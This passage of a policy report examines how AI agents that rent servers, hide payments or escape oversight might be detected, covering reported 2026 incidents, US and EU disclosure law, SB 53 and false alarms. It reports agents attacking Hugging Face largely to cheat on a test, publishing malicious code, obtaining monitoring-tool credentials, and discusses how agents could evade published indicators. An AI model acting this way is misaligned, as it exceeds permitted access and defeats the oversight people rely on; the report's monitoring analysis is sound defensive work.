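The Arcadia paper, dated 23 June 2026, says that nobody had confirmed a real incident of lost control. The disclosures of July and August may change that, depending on how loss of control is defined. IST reserves the term for cases where operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what a system does. Engineers could still stop these models, so the incidents would not qualify. Bollinger and colleagues treat loss of control as a matter of degree, so the incidents could count as milder cases. Either way, they are real cases against which to check the traces.

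Public code was a better source of warning signs than its medium rating suggests. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published and the malicious code offered to the open-source project both appeared on sites that anyone can inspect, and in the second case an ordinary maintainer recognised the problem. But all these agents were taking hacking tests, which made them unusually likely to leave evidence in code.

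The attack on Hugging Face also showed a mismatch between sophistication and purpose, but outsiders could not have used it as a warning sign. The agents took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, largely to cheat on a test. While this was happening, Hugging Face could see that the attack was sophisticated but had no way to know its purpose.

Monitoring traffic to model providers would probably have added nothing, because the models were running on OpenAI's machines and OpenAI was not monitoring their reasoning. Procurement records would have contained nothing either, because the agents bought nothing. These few cases are therefore stronger evidence for public reporting and monitoring by developers than for using financial or institutional records.

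### What sharing would require

Suppose an agent rents a server in a company's name, pays from a cryptocurrency wallet and later moves into a workshop where the landlord holds the electricity account. The cloud provider has the company's name and the wallet, and the utility has the landlord's name and an address. The two sets of records have no detail in common, so a computer could not match them even if the provider and the utility shared all their records. Somebody would first have to link them through a lease or a delivery address.

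Bollinger and colleagues want the records to go to an international monitoring body that is independent of any one government and of the AI industry. They estimate that the body would need about $50 million for its first two or three years, mainly from philanthropists. It could not force anyone to share data. One interviewee thought voluntary sharing "deeply unlikely" and saw regulation as the only realistic route. Bollinger and colleagues nevertheless recommend starting with voluntary arrangements like those that financial firms use to exchange signs of fraud, because they expect a mandate to fail politically. They concede that the financial schemes took years to become useful.

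The law limits what each watcher can disclose. In the United States:

- **Banks** can send suspicious activity reports to the Treasury. They can also exchange information with other financial institutions about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Neither route reaches a cloud provider or a utility.
- **Cloud providers** generally cannot volunteer a customer's records to the government, although the Stored Communications Act makes exceptions for emergencies that threaten life and for protecting the provider's own property. The act is less strict about giving account records, as opposed to the contents of messages, to private companies. Contracts and privacy laws may still forbid it.
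- **Utilities** follow rules that vary by state. California generally requires the customer's consent or a legal order before a utility shares data on electricity use.

In the European Union, anyone who shares personal data needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation, such as a legal duty or a legitimate interest that outweighs the customer's interests.

Most of these routes for reporting to the authorities assume a suspected crime or an immediate danger. An agent that rents an unneeded server with its employer's card may involve neither. In that case, the provider can always ask its own customer whether somebody ordered the server, which is both the most useful disclosure and the easiest legally.

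An alert also has to reach somebody who can act on it. A cloud provider can suspend an account within minutes, a bank can close an account, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze a wallet. A utility usually has no grounds to disconnect a customer who pays, and the police need evidence of a crime. The proposed monitoring body could not take any of these actions, because Bollinger and colleagues deliberately separate monitoring from emergency response. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes the risk of lost control as increasingly plausible and still unaddressed, so emergency response is missing as well as monitoring.

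### Who has to report an incident

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, adds that developers must report sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury.

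The law's definition of an incident is so narrow that an AI system could rent servers for a year without meeting it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the theft of model weights that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

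Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in either. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the gap a mistake. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI now wanted a stronger version of the law it had once opposed. On 18 November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

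SB 53 does not require cloud providers, banks or utilities to report incidents they observe, but they can use the reporting channel that the state must open to the public, according to the bill's text, published by Sidley. The bill also exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Officials may pass a report to other parts of government, but the law does not provide a way to warn a bank or a rental market that the same agent might approach next. The state's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and should at least show whether anyone has used the system. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

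The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code counts a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems as such a breach, so it comes closer to covering infrastructure acquisition than California's law does. The EU and California both place the reporting duty on developers. A separate EU cybersecurity law, NIS2, applies to cloud providers, data centres and energy companies, and requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. But it concerns disruption or damage to services, so a customer renting a server and paying the bill would not trigger a warning.

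### False alarms, privacy and evasion

Neither group has tested its indicators on a mix of known cases and harmless ones, so nobody knows how often they would be right. One of Arcadia's interviewees, who had worked for years on automatic detection of unusual server behaviour, said "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written rules for known threats had worked better. Because genuine cases are so rare, even a fairly accurate indicator would produce mostly false alarms.

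Bollinger and colleagues reply that evidence will accumulate only if somebody starts collecting it. They recommend adding autonomous agents to the exercises in which security teams attack their own organisations. Researchers could run a similar test at a few providers, with their managers' permission, by having an agent rent servers under a test company's name and counting how many staff notice. This would measure missed cases, and running the same indicators on ordinary accounts would measure false alarms.

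Pooled monitoring would mostly expose people who have done nothing wrong. In the opening section's invented example, a cloud provider's test wrongly flagged about 10,000 customers. If the provider shared those names, a bank and a utility would learn that these customers were under suspicion, and either might refuse to serve them. Some traces also put people under suspicion for being private. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that a missing online history is as typical of a private person as of an AI agent.

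One safeguard would be to let a watcher ask about a customer only when its own records give it a reason. Another would be to use private set intersection only on customers the companies have already flagged. These measures reduce the exposure but also catch less, because an acquisition that looks ordinary to each watcher separately would never start an inquiry. Anonymous data can show that unusual activity is increasing, but somebody must eventually identify an account to stop it.

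An AI system could also read the published indicators and avoid them. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool in July, so an agent might even learn what its watchers see. Bollinger and colleagues therefore publish their general framework but suggest keeping the detailed signatures within trusted groups. That conflicts with their wish for wide participation, because amateur investigators cannot look for signatures known only to those groups.

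Secrecy matters less for indicators that are hard to avoid. If an agent learns that working at night looks suspicious, it can wait until morning. But knowing that a provider will phone the company's named director doesn't help it much, because it still needs a person who will answer and confirm the order.
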